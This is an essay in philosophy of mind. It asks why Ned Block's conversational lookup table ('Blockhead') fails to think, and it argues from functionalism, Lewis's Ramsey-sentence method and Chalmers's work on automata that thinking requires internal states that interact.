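# Interacting internal states as the difference between thinking and table lookup

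## The conversational lookup table and the question it raises

The conversational lookup table is an imaginary machine that takes part in a typed conversation by finding the conversation so far in a stored list and typing the reply that goes with it. The philosopher Ned Block used it as a counterexample to a theory of intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), and philosophers now usually call it Blockhead. The machine would reply sensibly to anything anyone typed, for as long as the test lasted, but Block holds that it would have no intelligence. By "intelligence" he means the possession of thought or reason, so the question is whether the machine thinks at all.

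In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) says that almost everyone who hears the argument accepts its conclusion, though he does not. People find it much harder to say why the machine doesn't think. The reason matters because whatever the table lacks may be what separates thinking from producing suitable words.

### The theory Block set out to refute

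The theory grew out of a test for machines that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaced the question whether machines can think with a question about a game. In the game's usual form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He took success to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary, because a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose by behaving too unlike a person.

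Behaviourism is the view that facts about minds are just facts about behaviour, including how a creature would behave in circumstances it never meets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example, in which "Henry has a toothache" means only that Henry is disposed, all else being equal, to moan and rub his jaw. A behaviourist about intelligence could similarly say that to be intelligent is to be disposed to pass Turing's test.

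Block thinks this version is too weak to be worth refuting, so he repairs it before attacking it. Its weakness is that it relies on judges, and whether a machine thinks can hardly depend on how gullible its judges are. They may reject a machine that really thinks because its style is machine-like, and they may accept one that plainly does not think. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines of code, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. It would reply to "My father is afraid of everybody" by asking what else came to mind when the speaker thought of his father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

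So Block removes the judge. He grants the behaviourist, for the sake of argument, a definition of a "sensible" reply that uses no mental terms, which is a large concession. He then changes "disposition" to "capacity", because a paralysed person, or a clever one who has decided to play dumb, can have the capacity to answer sensibly without the disposition to do so. The repaired proposal is that intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to answer any sequence of verbal stimuli with a sensible sequence of replies. The system must therefore have a good answer for everything the questioner might have typed, not just happen to have one for each question he did type.

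The familiar objections to behaviourism do not apply to this proposal. An actor can feign pain perfectly without feeling any, which shows that pain behaviour is not sufficient for pain. But it is hard to see how anyone could feign intelligence perfectly, under unlimited questioning, without having it. Block therefore needed a new kind of counterexample, which the lookup table provides.

### How the machine works

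Block begins by defining a typable string of sentences as one that a human typist can type within an hour. Because typing speed and the number of keys are both limited, the set of typable strings is enormous but finite.

Within that set, Block picks out the sensible strings, which read as a conversation in which at least one party makes sense throughout. If the judge goes first and the parties alternate sentences, a string is sensible when every even-numbered sentence is a reasonable thing to say at that point. The judge's sentences can be anything. The standard for the replies is relaxed too, since nonsense is a sensible answer to a request for nonsense. Block imagines a large, clever team of programmers with "a very large grant" who list every sensible string. To keep the replies convincing, they pretend to be one particular person, Block's Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has sat her down at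 a teletype to answer silly questions.

The programmers record the strings on tape and leave. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine searches the tape for strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, again picks one at random, and types its fourth sentence. This goes on until the hour is up. If the programmers have done their job, the search always finds a match, because the tape contains every remark the judge could make at any point, followed by a good reply.

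The argument does not require the machine to communicate by typing. Block points out that an intelligent creature could have eyes like a film camera, which pass on a series of pictures made of black and white dots. At a given resolution there are finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle list those sequences, as they listed the judge's remarks, and pair each with a bodily movement, producing a robot that acted by lookup alone for its whole life.

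### Three designs

People who discuss Blockhead often confuse three machines that could give the same replies but work differently inside. The one just described is the string searcher. It stores complete conversations, and to continue one it must keep either a record of what both parties have typed so far or the set of stored strings that still fit.

Block also describes a tree searcher. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark. Below each reply they list every remark the judge could make next, with one reply to each, and so on down. A conversation is then a path from the top of the tree to the bottom. The machine keeps track of its place in the tree, which we can call the active node. When the next remark arrives, it searches only the branches below that node, so it no longer has to compare whole conversations. Block regards this version as no more intelligent than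 the string searcher.

The direct table has a separate entry for every possible history. McDermott describes it as a set of key-value pairs. In his example, the key is an exchange in which the judge remarks on the sun, the machine says that the forecast was for rain, and the judge admits to lying. The value is the machine's next line, "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" Since the table has only one reply for each history, the judge's remarks alone determine everything the machine has said, so McDermott shortens the key by leaving out the machine's lines. This would not work with Block's original string searcher, because its random choices allow the same remarks from the judge to lead to different conversations. In its pure form, the direct table keeps nothing between turns. Someone or something outside it supplies the entire history each time, and it returns a reply in a single step.

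| Design | What the programmers store | What the machine does with a new remark | What it keeps for the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| String searcher | Every sensible conversation, complete | Finds the strings that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence | A record of the conversation, or the strings that still fit it |
| Tree searcher | One reply to each possible remark at each point, set out as branches | Finds the remark among the branches below its present place and types the reply | Its place in the tree |
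| Direct table | One reply for each possible history | Takes the whole history as a key and returns the reply paired with it | Nothing |

The direct table is also the oldest of the three. In 1956, in the opening pages of *Automata Studies*, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described a machine with a reply chosen in advance for every possible input, which it looks up in a "dictionary". The machine is a direct table because it looks up the input situation "including past history". They wrote that such a machine would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without matching the ordinary idea of it. As McDermott notes, they also believed that a definition of thinking must involve how a machine arrives at its responses. Jack Copeland, who quotes the passage in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, treats Block's version as a rediscovery. The philosopher Stephen White came up with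 the idea independently in 1982.

The differences hardly affect Block's argument, because he needs only one machine that talks well and does not think. But they are important to anyone who wants to explain the machine's failure to think by what it lacks internally, because a claim about the states a machine carries from one turn to the next could be true of a tree searcher and false of a direct table.

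### A machine too big to build

To work out how long the list would be, Block starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical sentences twenty words long. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily," that 10^15 of these are also meaningful, and that an hour-long test takes about 100 of them. With 10^15 candidates for each of 100 places, the number of strings is (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

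The figure is rough in both directions. It leaves out every conversation in which the judge types gibberish, for which the machine must also have an answer, and it includes a great many in which the replies have nothing to do with the questions. A tree does better. On Block's own numbers, a tree with a single reply to each remark branches only at the judge's fifty sentences, so it contains about 10^750 complete conversations. McDermott, who lets the judge type up to 500 characters a turn, drawn mostly from a dictionary of 10,000 common words, counts some 3.3 × 10^367 possible inputs at a single point in the conversation. He puts a tree of fifty exchanges at about 10^17,500 nodes. (The fiftieth power of 10^367 is 10^18,350, but nothing hangs on the difference.)

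Block replies that his argument needs the machine to be only logically possible. In 1981 he speculated about regions of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and the tapes might fit inside a head. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995), he said that the machine is not physically possible, but he thought this did not weaken the argument. A definition of a concept has to hold in every case that can be coherently described. No universe contains a married bachelor, whatever its physics. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, no universe would contain an unintelligent thing with that capacity. But the lookup table is a coherent description of such a thing.

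This is a good answer to someone who is defining thinking, but Copeland objects that Turing was not doing that. Turing spoke of a criterion for thinking, and said elsewhere that he did not aim to define it. Copeland reads him as claiming that, in the actual world, whatever does well in the game thinks. Copeland seems to be reading Turing correctly. Nobody in the actual world can store or search a table of this size, so Block's machine does not refute that more modest claim. It does refute the behaviourist definition, whether or not Turing held it.

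Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that a behaviourist could also amend the definition, so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by means that avert the explosion of memory lookup requires. Block objects that the amendment is ad hoc and may exclude human beings, whose minds perhaps only postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful. His main reply is that the amendment concedes his point, because it sets a condition on how a system produces its replies, which a behaviourist was supposed to do without.

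### What the machine is missing

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that point in that conversation. Block compares the machine with a two-way radio, whose sensible replies also come from somebody else's thinking. But the person at the other end of the radio has to hear the questions, whereas no signal from the judge ever reaches the programmers.

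Block's criticism of the lookup table doesn't apply to every program that owes its abilities to programmers. He agrees that programmers may build an intelligent machine, presumably by giving it general ways to learn and solve problems, and says that the intelligence would then be the machine's own. He ultimately denies that the lookup table is intelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort", not because its programmers supplied its answers. In a footnote, he imagines the same machine coming into being by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, and judges it exactly as unintelligent as before.

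Block concludes from this that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could match in everything they do, and would do under any questioning, while one is fully intelligent and the other not at all. Psychologism rules out at least one way of producing behaviour as unintelligent, but it does not require all thinkers to work as humans do. Block says that Martians with quite different psychological mechanisms could be intelligent.

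It also leaves open which differences in processing count. Functionalism, the theory of mind that largely replaced behaviourism, suggests an answer. Functionalists hold that what makes something a particular mental state is its causal relations to inputs, behaviour and other mental states. In a simple version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. What the state is made of does not matter, so a silicon creature could be in pain. A behaviourist could accept most of this definition, but not the parts about the belief and the desires. Many functionalists say that the lookup table does not think because it has no inner states related to one another in these ways.

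Block wrote that the lookup-table machine lacks the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires. He added that this richness perhaps has something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, and that he wished he could say more. He did not think he had to, because one can reject a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive without having a better theory of life. Elsewhere in the same paper, he calls it plausible that to be intelligent is to have beliefs, desires and other such states that change in certain ways because of changes in one another and in sensory input, an idea for which he thanks the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. But he raises it while discussing what behaviourists can consistently say, and does not use it to explain what is wrong with the lookup table. If the machine does not think, is that because it has no internal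 states that act on one another to produce what it says?

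## Why functionalists require mental states to act on one another

Functionalists' requirement that mental states act on one another goes back to an objection that the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both published in 1957 against the behaviourists' attempt to define ordinary mental states, such as wanting an ice cream, one at a time. The requirement was not introduced to exclude the lookup table, since Block described his machine some two decades after the objection was published.

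### Why mental states resist definition one at a time

A behaviourist might define wanting an ice-cream cone as a disposition to take one when it is offered. Block (2007), retelling an objection to this view in *What Is Functionalism?*, points out that someone who wants a cone will take it only if she knows what it is. She will refuse it if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke, or if she wants something else more, such as not owing the giver a favour. The behaviourist can add "other things being equal", but Block replies that a behaviourist is not entitled to the phrase, because the only way to say which other things must be equal is to mention the person's other beliefs and desires.

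Beliefs are also hard to define by behaviour alone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gene believes that it is going to rain but leaves home without a coat or umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. What a belief makes someone do depends on what he wants, and what a desire makes him do depends on what he believes, so a behaviourist who tries to define either one soon has to mention the other.

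The same behaviour can also come from different states, as when an actor pretends to be in pain. David Armstrong, one of the first functionalists, concluded that the concepts of purpose, perception and belief "must be introduced together or not at all".

### Defining a whole set of states at once

David Lewis's *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) uses a detective story to explain how terms for mental states can be introduced together without circularity. A detective tells the company in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z the lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. Nobody has heard these names before, but by the end everyone knows what they mean. X is whoever did the things X does in the story, including those X did with Y and Z. If the story is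 true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

The detective could have begun "There are three people such that..." and explained the crime just as well. Logicians call that version of a theory its Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

Lewis treats words like "pain" and "belief" as if they were the detective's X, Y and Z. The story is commonsense psychology, and to write it down he would collect all the platitudes about how mental states, sensory stimuli and bodily responses cause one another. A platitude belongs in the collection only if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis compares this knowledge to our knowledge of grammar, since we can tell which explanations of behaviour fit it but can't set out its principles. Commonsense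 functionalists take the causal relations from this shared knowledge, while other functionalists take them from experimental psychology.

In symbols, the platitudes make one long sentence, T(s₁, …, sₙ), in which s₁ to sₙ are the names of mental states. Replacing the names with variables gives the Ramsey sentence:

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ)

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so the sentence means that some set of states has all the causal relations the platitudes describe. Each mental state can then be defined by its place in the set. If x₃ is the variable that replaced "pain", then a person is in pain if and only if

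∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [T(x₁, …, xₙ) and the person has x₃].

No mental words remain in the definition, so it isn't circular. But it still brings in all the other mental states, through their variables.

A miniature theory with one belief, one desire and one action shows how this works. It has three platitudes:

- A cone in front of someone's open eyes tends to cause the belief that there is ice cream within reach.
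- A long walk in the heat tends to cause the desire for ice cream.
- That belief and that desire together tend to make the person's arm stretch out towards the cone, and neither does so without the other.

The Ramsey sentence of this theory is that there are two states, x and y, such that a cone in front of the eyes tends to cause x, a long hot walk tends to cause y, and x and y together tend to make the arm stretch out, though neither does so without the other. On this theory, Anna believes that ice cream is within reach if she is in the state that fills the place of x, and she wants ice cream if she is in the state that fills the place of y, whatever the two states are made of.

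A machine could instead use a list of four entries: cone and walk, cone and no walk, walk and no cone, and neither. Only the first entry is paired with reaching, so the machine reaches for the cone exactly when Anna would. But if it matches the whole situation to an entry in one step, with no internal state caused by the cone alone or by the walk alone, then it has no pair of states to fill the places of x and y. The Ramsey sentence is therefore false of the machine, even though its behaviour matches Anna's.

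The miniature theory is also far too easy to satisfy. A light sensor and a thermometer wired to the same motor would come close, and nobody thinks they believe or want anything. Block calls a similar miniature theory of his own "ridiculously simple", and says the definitions it yields would look less silly if the theory were more complex. Commonsense psychology contains a vast number of platitudes, and a single belief has a place in many of them. So two states that work together can be a belief and a desire only if they belong to a much larger network.

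### Combination at one time, succession over time

Lewis suggests a general form for the platitudes: someone who is in a certain combination of mental states and receives certain stimuli tends to go into certain other mental states and make certain movements. This form contains two requirements that are easy to confuse. The first, combination, is that several states must jointly produce behaviour at a given time, as Anna's belief and desire do. The second, succession, is that earlier states must cause later ones in the right way.

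The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson (2007) emphasise the requirement of succession in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*. They point out that believing the Earth to be flat is irrational only given what else the believer thinks and what has happened to him. Being intelligent, they say, centrally involves trains of thought in which earlier thoughts cause later ones in the right way. They imagine a brain scientist whose probe causes the crucial thought that enables you to announce a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers. The proof would be either a fluke or a sign of the scientist's intelligence, not yours.

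Functionalists also hold that a belief is defined partly by the other beliefs it tends to cause. Part of what makes a belief the belief that if P then Q is that someone who has it, and also believes that P, tends as a result to believe that Q. If Anna believes that the bell is ringing, and that if the bell is ringing then the ice-cream van has come, she will tend to conclude that the van has come. Her two beliefs together produce another belief rather than a movement.

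The words "in the right way" are hard to replace with anything more exact. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Michael Pelczar describes someone who believes that the rooster is crowing and that if it is crowing then the sun is about to rise. These beliefs somehow give him a stroke, and the resulting brain damage makes him believe that the sun is about to rise. His earlier beliefs have caused the belief they support, but he hasn't inferred it. Pelczar considers two repairs, requiring either that the conclusion follow in all similar possible situations or that it be highly probable given the premises. He leaves the matter open and points out that every theory of inference faces the same difficulty.

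A system can satisfy one requirement without the other. Block describes a drinks machine that switches between two internal states when it receives a nickel. Nobody can fully describe the first state without mentioning the second, so the machine has a rudimentary kind of succession. But it is in only one state at a time, so the two never combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that early functionalists modelled minds on machines of this sort, and that most later ones turned to Lewis's method because each state of such a machine is a state of the whole machine. The states of the light sensor and thermometer do combine, to drive a motor, but neither leads to any further state.

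The second requirement resembles a suggestion Block credits to Shoemaker, that to be intelligent is to have beliefs and desires that change one another in certain ways. Intelligence would then be what Block calls a second-order property, the property of having other properties that meet some condition. If so, a behaviourist theory of intelligence fails if the behaviourist theories of belief and desire fail.

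Behaviourists could hardly accept the suggestion, because they usually denied that mental states are causes. Gilbert Ryle, the best-known philosophical behaviourist, held that brittleness does not cause a glass to break, because calling the glass brittle is just saying that it breaks easily. If a belief is a disposition in Ryle's sense, it cannot cause another belief to change.

### The argument against the lookup table

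These requirements yield an argument that the lookup table does not think:

1. Anything that thinks has beliefs, desires or other mental states of that kind.
2. A state is a belief or a desire only if it belongs to a network of states that combine to produce behaviour and that cause later states of the network in the right way.
3. The lookup table has no such network of states.
4. Therefore, the lookup table does not think.

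The conclusion follows from the premises, and the argument uses only half of functionalism, the claim that a mind must have the network. Block rejects the other half, that anything with the network has a mind. He says that a robot arguably has no thoughts of its own if the computer controlling it uses a description of your psychology to work out what you would do. Yet he can accept this argument, and he comes close to giving it in footnotes to his 1981 paper. In one, he writes that the lookup table "has no mental states". In another, he explains that certain machines that manipulate symbols are not intelligent because the causal relations among their states do not match those among ours.

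Someone could deny that thinking requires beliefs and desires, and so keep a behaviourist account of intelligence while giving up behaviourism about the rest of the mind. Block finds this combination odd, although he thinks Daniel Dennett came close to holding it. He suggests that computer scientists don't notice the oddness because they want machines that reason and solve problems, and aren't interested in making machines that believe or desire. But it is hard to say what reasoning is without mentioning belief or something very like it, since someone who reasons accepts a conclusion because he accepts some premises. If "thinking" means the possession of thought or reason, as it does for Block, the argument's first premise looks safe.

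Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson accept the third premise, which concerns how the machine works, because they think a lookup table's history determines which stored entry it uses next but not what that entry contains.

Most of the philosophical disagreement is about the second premise. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson defend it by arguing that everyone already knows, at least implicitly, that beliefs must develop in the right way. They conclude that Blockhead refutes input-output functionalism, on which only the relation of inputs to outputs matters to having a mind, but does not damage commonsense functionalism. They add that we could have seen this at once, because we judge by intuition that Blockhead has no thoughts, and commonsense functionalism is the version most concerned to respect clear intuitions.

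The last point is hasty. If a theory simply adopted every clear intuition about cases, no such case could count against it, but it also couldn't explain why the machine doesn't think. The succession requirement does offer an explanation if it is common knowledge, which it probably is. People call a belief unreasonable because of what else the believer thinks, and they give little credit for a right answer reached without a train of thought.

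### Whether behaviour is enough to explain the verdict

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine has no intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processing. He takes the example to support some version of behaviourism, and cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside a thinker. If that view is right, a thinker needs no network of interacting states, and the second premise is false.

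For this to be right, something must be wrong with the machine's behaviour. One candidate is that it only exchanges words. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson make that complaint about John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. They say that the man and the book together don't even understand the Chinese word for "book", because they cannot respond to a book, only to words. The same is true of a lookup table that can only type.

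In Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's version of the lookup robot, a man called Jones has a twin whose chip stores a response to every stimulus that could reach his body in 150 years. Whatever Jones would do with a book, his twin would do too. Anyone who denies that the typing machine thinks because of its behaviour must therefore either find something wrong with the twin's behaviour or accept that the twin thinks. A behaviourist could consistently accept this, but would then no longer agree with Block about lookup machines in general.

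Another candidate is the time limit. A table built for an hour's conversation has no entries for the second hour. Block replies that programmers could in principle build a table for a test of any given length, and that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a five-hundred-year test. An objector may say that we could go on indefinitely if we had unlimited memory and never got bored, while the table could not. Block agrees that there is probably such a difference. But to describe it, the objector has to distinguish memory from motivation and from the mechanisms that process language, which means referring to internal processes.

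Ben-Yami's objection has more force against another part of the case. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say that our verdict on Blockhead naturally extends what we think about familiar people, such as someone who can play chess only by asking an expert about every move, or who can find square roots only by looking them up. Those people get their answers in unusual ways, but their limits also show in their behaviour. The chess player cannot play once the expert goes home, and the other person cannot find the square root of a number that isn't in the table. So we cannot tell from these cases whether we withhold credit because of how people get their answers or because of what they are unable to do.

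Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's chess example can separate the two. They imagine a player who consults a diagram, prepared by experts, that gives a good reply to every legal move. If someone changes a rule of the game, the diagram may become useless, and the failure would show in the player's behaviour. But the experts could add replies for every possible rule change. The player could then cope with any of them, but a functionalist will say that the player still doesn't understand chess. A behaviourist may reply that we should be less sure of this when the diagram is so complete. The second premise does not depend on who is right, because Chisholm and Geach's argument for it concerned people who want ice cream or expect rain, not people who look up their answers.

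### Whether Lewis and Armstrong required interaction

Pelczar defends a version of functionalism that does not require mental states to act on one another. On his form of input-output functionalism, anything whose outputs depend on its inputs in the same way as yours has the same beliefs and desires as you, whatever happens in between, so Blockhead thinks. Pelczar classes Lewis and Armstrong as earlier holders of the same general view, and places Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson in a different school that is now dominant. If he is right about the history, Lewis and Armstrong, two of the founders of commonsense functionalism, did not require mental states to act on one another.

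The case is stronger for Armstrong. In 1968 he wrote that the concept of a mental state is primarily the concept of a state of a person "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour", and in some cases apt for being brought about by a certain sort of stimulus. Other mental states do not appear in this formula. Pelczar admits that Armstrong does not explicitly identify mental properties with input-output properties, but thinks he does so implicitly, because a brain's power to cause behaviour depends on how its outputs depend on its inputs. However, Armstrong later wrote that purpose, perception and belief must be introduced together or not at all, which suggests he thought the short formula needed filling in.

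Pelczar's classification does not fit what Lewis wrote. In the 1972 paper, Lewis defines a mental state by its causal connections to stimuli, responses and other mental states. In *Reduction of Mind*, he writes that mental states cause behaviour "singly or in combination" and change under the impact of other mental states. He also imagines a psychology with only three mental states, and says their joint role includes causal relations among the three. Pelczar is right that Lewis is concerned with what a state typically does, rather than what it does in every individual, but a state's typical effects include its effects on other mental states.

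Lewis's definition can require internal states between inputs and outputs even though, once variables have replaced the names of mental states, the remaining words mostly describe inputs, outputs and causation. That vocabulary makes the requirement easy to miss, and Block himself remarks that functionalism could be said to reduce the mind to "input-output structures". The miniature theory of ice cream, for example, mentions only a cone, a walk and an arm, yet it is false of the machine with four entries, whose inputs and outputs are the same as Anna's. Input-output functionalism would give that machine whatever beliefs it gives Anna, but Lewis's definition would not.

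Pelczar also gives an argument that does not depend on which philosophers held which views. He argues that our mental features are the ones primarily responsible for the behaviour we take as evidence of a mind, and that the brain's input-output features are primarily responsible for that behaviour. He concludes that our mental features are the brain's input-output features. By "primarily responsible" he means that beliefs typically cause the relevant behaviour directly, which he regards as a platitude. He allows exceptions, in which a belief affects behaviour only by causing something else.

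Yet beliefs often affect behavior only by leading to other beliefs. Anna's belief that if the bell is ringing then the van has come may move her arm only by leading her to conclude that the van has come. A list of platitudes that treated such cases as exceptions would leave out much of what everyone knows about reasoning. Pelczar concedes that his argument fails if there are good reasons to think the inner workings are necessary for belief, and the platitudes about inference seem to provide one.

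Lewis's own theory makes the second premise less strict than it looks. He holds that a state can count as a mental state while filling its role imperfectly, and that the boundary between filling it imperfectly and not filling it at all is vague. The detective may say that Y was in the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, and his story will still be about Peacock. So the premise should require only a network of states close enough to the one the platitudes describe, and a machine whose states had some of the right effects on one another might be a borderline case. The lookup table is not even a borderline case if it has no separate states that act on one another, but Pelczar also disputes that it lacks such states. He holds that a running lookup table's later states depend on its earlier ones as a reasoner's conclusions depend on his premises.

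## What it takes for internal states to interact

Whether Pelczar is right about the running lookup table depends on what it takes for two internal states to act on one another. We can define this by imagining that someone reaches into a system, changes one of its states and leaves the others alone. Two states, X and Y, interact in producing a third, Z, when both of these conditions hold:

- Someone could change X without changing Y, and could change Y without changing X.
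- What Z becomes when someone changes X depends on what Y is, and what Z becomes when someone changes Y depends on what X is.

Z can be another internal state or something the system does. Anna's belief and desire in the ice-cream theory meet both conditions. When she comes to believe that ice cream is within reach, her arm stretches out if she wants ice cream and stays where it is if she doesn't.

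States can follow one another without interacting. Traffic lights on a timer show red and then green, but if someone unscrewed the red bulb, the green light would still come on at the usual time. States can also vary together without interacting. A barometer falls before a storm because low pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down wouldn't start a storm. Block's drinks machine has no interacting states because it is only ever in one state at a time.

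Statisticians use the word "interaction" more strictly, to mean that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Two bags of flour on a kitchen scale do not interact in this sense, because swapping a one-kilogram bag for a two-kilogram bag adds a kilogram to the reading whatever the other bag weighs. They do interact in the sense defined here, because the reading depends on both bags. The looser sense suits the functionalists' requirement that states produce something jointly. Someone who adds up a bill in her head puts two numbers together, and it would be odd to deny this just because addition is so regular.

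### An adding table and an adding program

Suppose two machines add three digits, a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. One is a table with a row for each of the 1,000 possible inputs, and each row contains the answer. The other is a program that adds a and b, stores the result as s, and then adds c to s. There are 19 possible values of s, from 0 to 18.

Given 2, 3 and 4, both machines output 9. Inside the program, s is 5. If someone sets s to 8 after the first step and leaves c alone, the program outputs 12. If c had been 0, it would have output 8, and if c had been 9, it would have output 17. The same change to s works for every c, because the second step adds c to whatever number is in s. The change always raises the output by 3, but the new output depends on c, so s and c interact in the sense defined above.

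The table has no s to set. To make it match the program with s set to 8, someone would have to rewrite the ten rows that begin with 2 and 3, one for each value of c. Nothing in the table connects these rows, so someone could rewrite nine and forget the last. The table would then give 12 for 2, 3, 4 but still give 14 for 2, 3, 9. Changing s alone could not produce that pattern of errors in the program.

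A lasting fault makes the contrast larger. If the program's second step treated every stored 5 as an 8, the program would give wrong answers to sixty inputs, because six pairs of digits add up to 5 and each can come with ten values of c. The table would need sixty separate errors to match. An observer who saw only the answers might reasonably guess from those errors that the machine had an s inside it, but could not be sure, since anyone can write a table with the same errors.

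Changing s differs from changing the input, even though the table also answers 12 when given 5, 3 and 4. When someone sets s to 8, a and b remain 2 and 3. Changing a from 2 to 7 at that stage has no effect on the program's answer, because a could affect the answer only through s. The table has no stage at which a and b have already affected the result and c has not.

The definition is still easier to satisfy than this example suggests. A machine might copy the three digits into separate registers before consulting the 1,000-row table. Someone could change one copy without changing the others, and the answer would depend on all three, so the copies interact. But this machine has no state like s, which is worked out from part of the input and then used with the rest. Functionalists need states of that kind. When Anna concludes from the sound of the bell that the ice-cream van has come, her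 conclusion isn't a copy of the sound, and she can combine it with whatever desires she has.

### States that are single labels and states that have parts

The philosopher David Chalmers describes two kinds of abstract machine that differ in just this respect. A finite-state automaton, as Chalmers explains in *On Implementing a Computation* (1994), has a list of internal states, a list of inputs and a list of outputs. For each internal state S and input I, a rule gives the next state and the output:

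(S, I) → (S′, O′)

Each state is a single label. It determines which rules apply, and has no parts.

A combinatorial-state automaton has a state made of components, written as a list, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Each component has its own range of values, and the rules give the new value of each component as a function of the old components and the input. Just before its second step, the adding program is in state [5, 4], where s is 5 and c is 4. Setting s to 8 changes the state to [8, 4]. If we instead gave each of the 19 × 10 = 190 combinations its own label, the labels would not show that [5, 4] and [5, 9] have the same value of s.

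Replacing each combination of states in a finite combinatorial-state automaton with a single label gives a finite-state automaton with the same inputs and outputs. But Chalmers points out that a physical system must meet very different conditions to implement each one. To implement the finite-state automaton, it needs physical states that correspond to the labels, and each state and input must reliably cause the next state and output that the rules require. To implement the combinatorial-state automaton, it also needs a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the rules specify. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012) connects this with Lewis's theory. If a pattern of causal interaction defines belief, then two systems whose parts share that pattern also share their beliefs, apart from whatever the environment contributes.

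Chalmers stipulates that each component must correspond to a different physical region. He shows that without some such condition, anything that implemented the single-label automaton would also implement the one with parts. For example, suppose the adding table has a single pointer, which moves to the row for 2, 3, 4. We could say that the table is "in state s = 5" whenever the pointer is at one of the sixty rows whose first two digits add up to 5, and "in state c = 4" whenever it is at one of the hundred rows that end in 4. The table would then seem to have both s and c, although both describe the position of one pointer and the machine has no separate parts that hold them.

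The condition that each state have its own region may be too strict. Chalmers gives the example of virtual memory, in which a computer keeps a value wherever there is free space and uses a pointer to find it again. The value has no region of its own, yet the computer can change it separately. For states to interact, it must be possible to change each one by itself, and putting them in different regions is the simplest way to guarantee this.

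### Why a thinker and a table can share all their labels

Anna and a lookup table that talks exactly as she does are the same finite-state automaton, at least for an hour's conversation. If we ignore chance, Anna's condition at any point in the hour determines how she would reply to every further series of remarks. We can give two conditions the same label whenever they would lead to the same replies for the rest of the hour. Block showed that a person can type only finitely many things in an hour, so there are only finitely many labels. Each label and the next remark together determine Anna's reply and her next label.

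We can do the same for the lookup table. The labels depend only on replies, and the table gives the same replies as Anna, so we get the same labels and the same rules. We therefore can't tell Anna from the table using this kind of description.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, proves that a functionalist usually can't distinguish Anna from the table by choosing a larger automaton, with more labels than the replies require. Any system that gives the right replies and keeps a record of its inputs can implement the larger automaton too. We pair each possible record with the label that the automaton reaches when given the remarks in that record. When a new remark arrives, the record grows by one remark, and the longer record is already paired with the label that the automaton's rules require. The pairing also covers remarks that nobody makes. If the automaton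 has labels that it never reaches from its starting point, the system also needs a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, so that each setting can stand for a different starting point.

Chalmers calls the result "quite counterintuitive". One of his machines outputs zero for any number it receives, while another exhaustively calculates whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. The first machine implements the second if it is given a dial and a record of its inputs. Block's string searcher, which keeps a record of the conversation, is the sort of system the proof requires. Chalmers thinks the result may mean that a giant lookup table implements every finite-state automaton. He notes that a finite table eventually runs out, but adds that a human with a finite lifetime may have the same limit.

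Chalmers also gives a second argument for this conclusion. A theorem of automata theory implies that any two finite-state automata that produce the same outputs from the same inputs implement a common, simpler automaton. If a system's mind depends only on the simplest automaton that produces its behaviour, and any further structure is just a detail of how the system is built, then two systems that behave alike must have the same mental states, and functionalism is no better than behaviourism. He says that functionalists must either accept that the further structure matters to the mind or stop describing minds as finite-state automata.

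They should do the latter. If a functionalist kept the labels and insisted on further structure, the proof about records would still apply, because it shows that the string searcher has the further labels too. A single label for Anna's whole condition also describes her poorly, because it cannot show that she might have kept the desire and lost the belief. Lewis's method uses one variable for her belief and another for her desire, and the miniature theory describes what they do together.

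### The claim that a rock can compute anything

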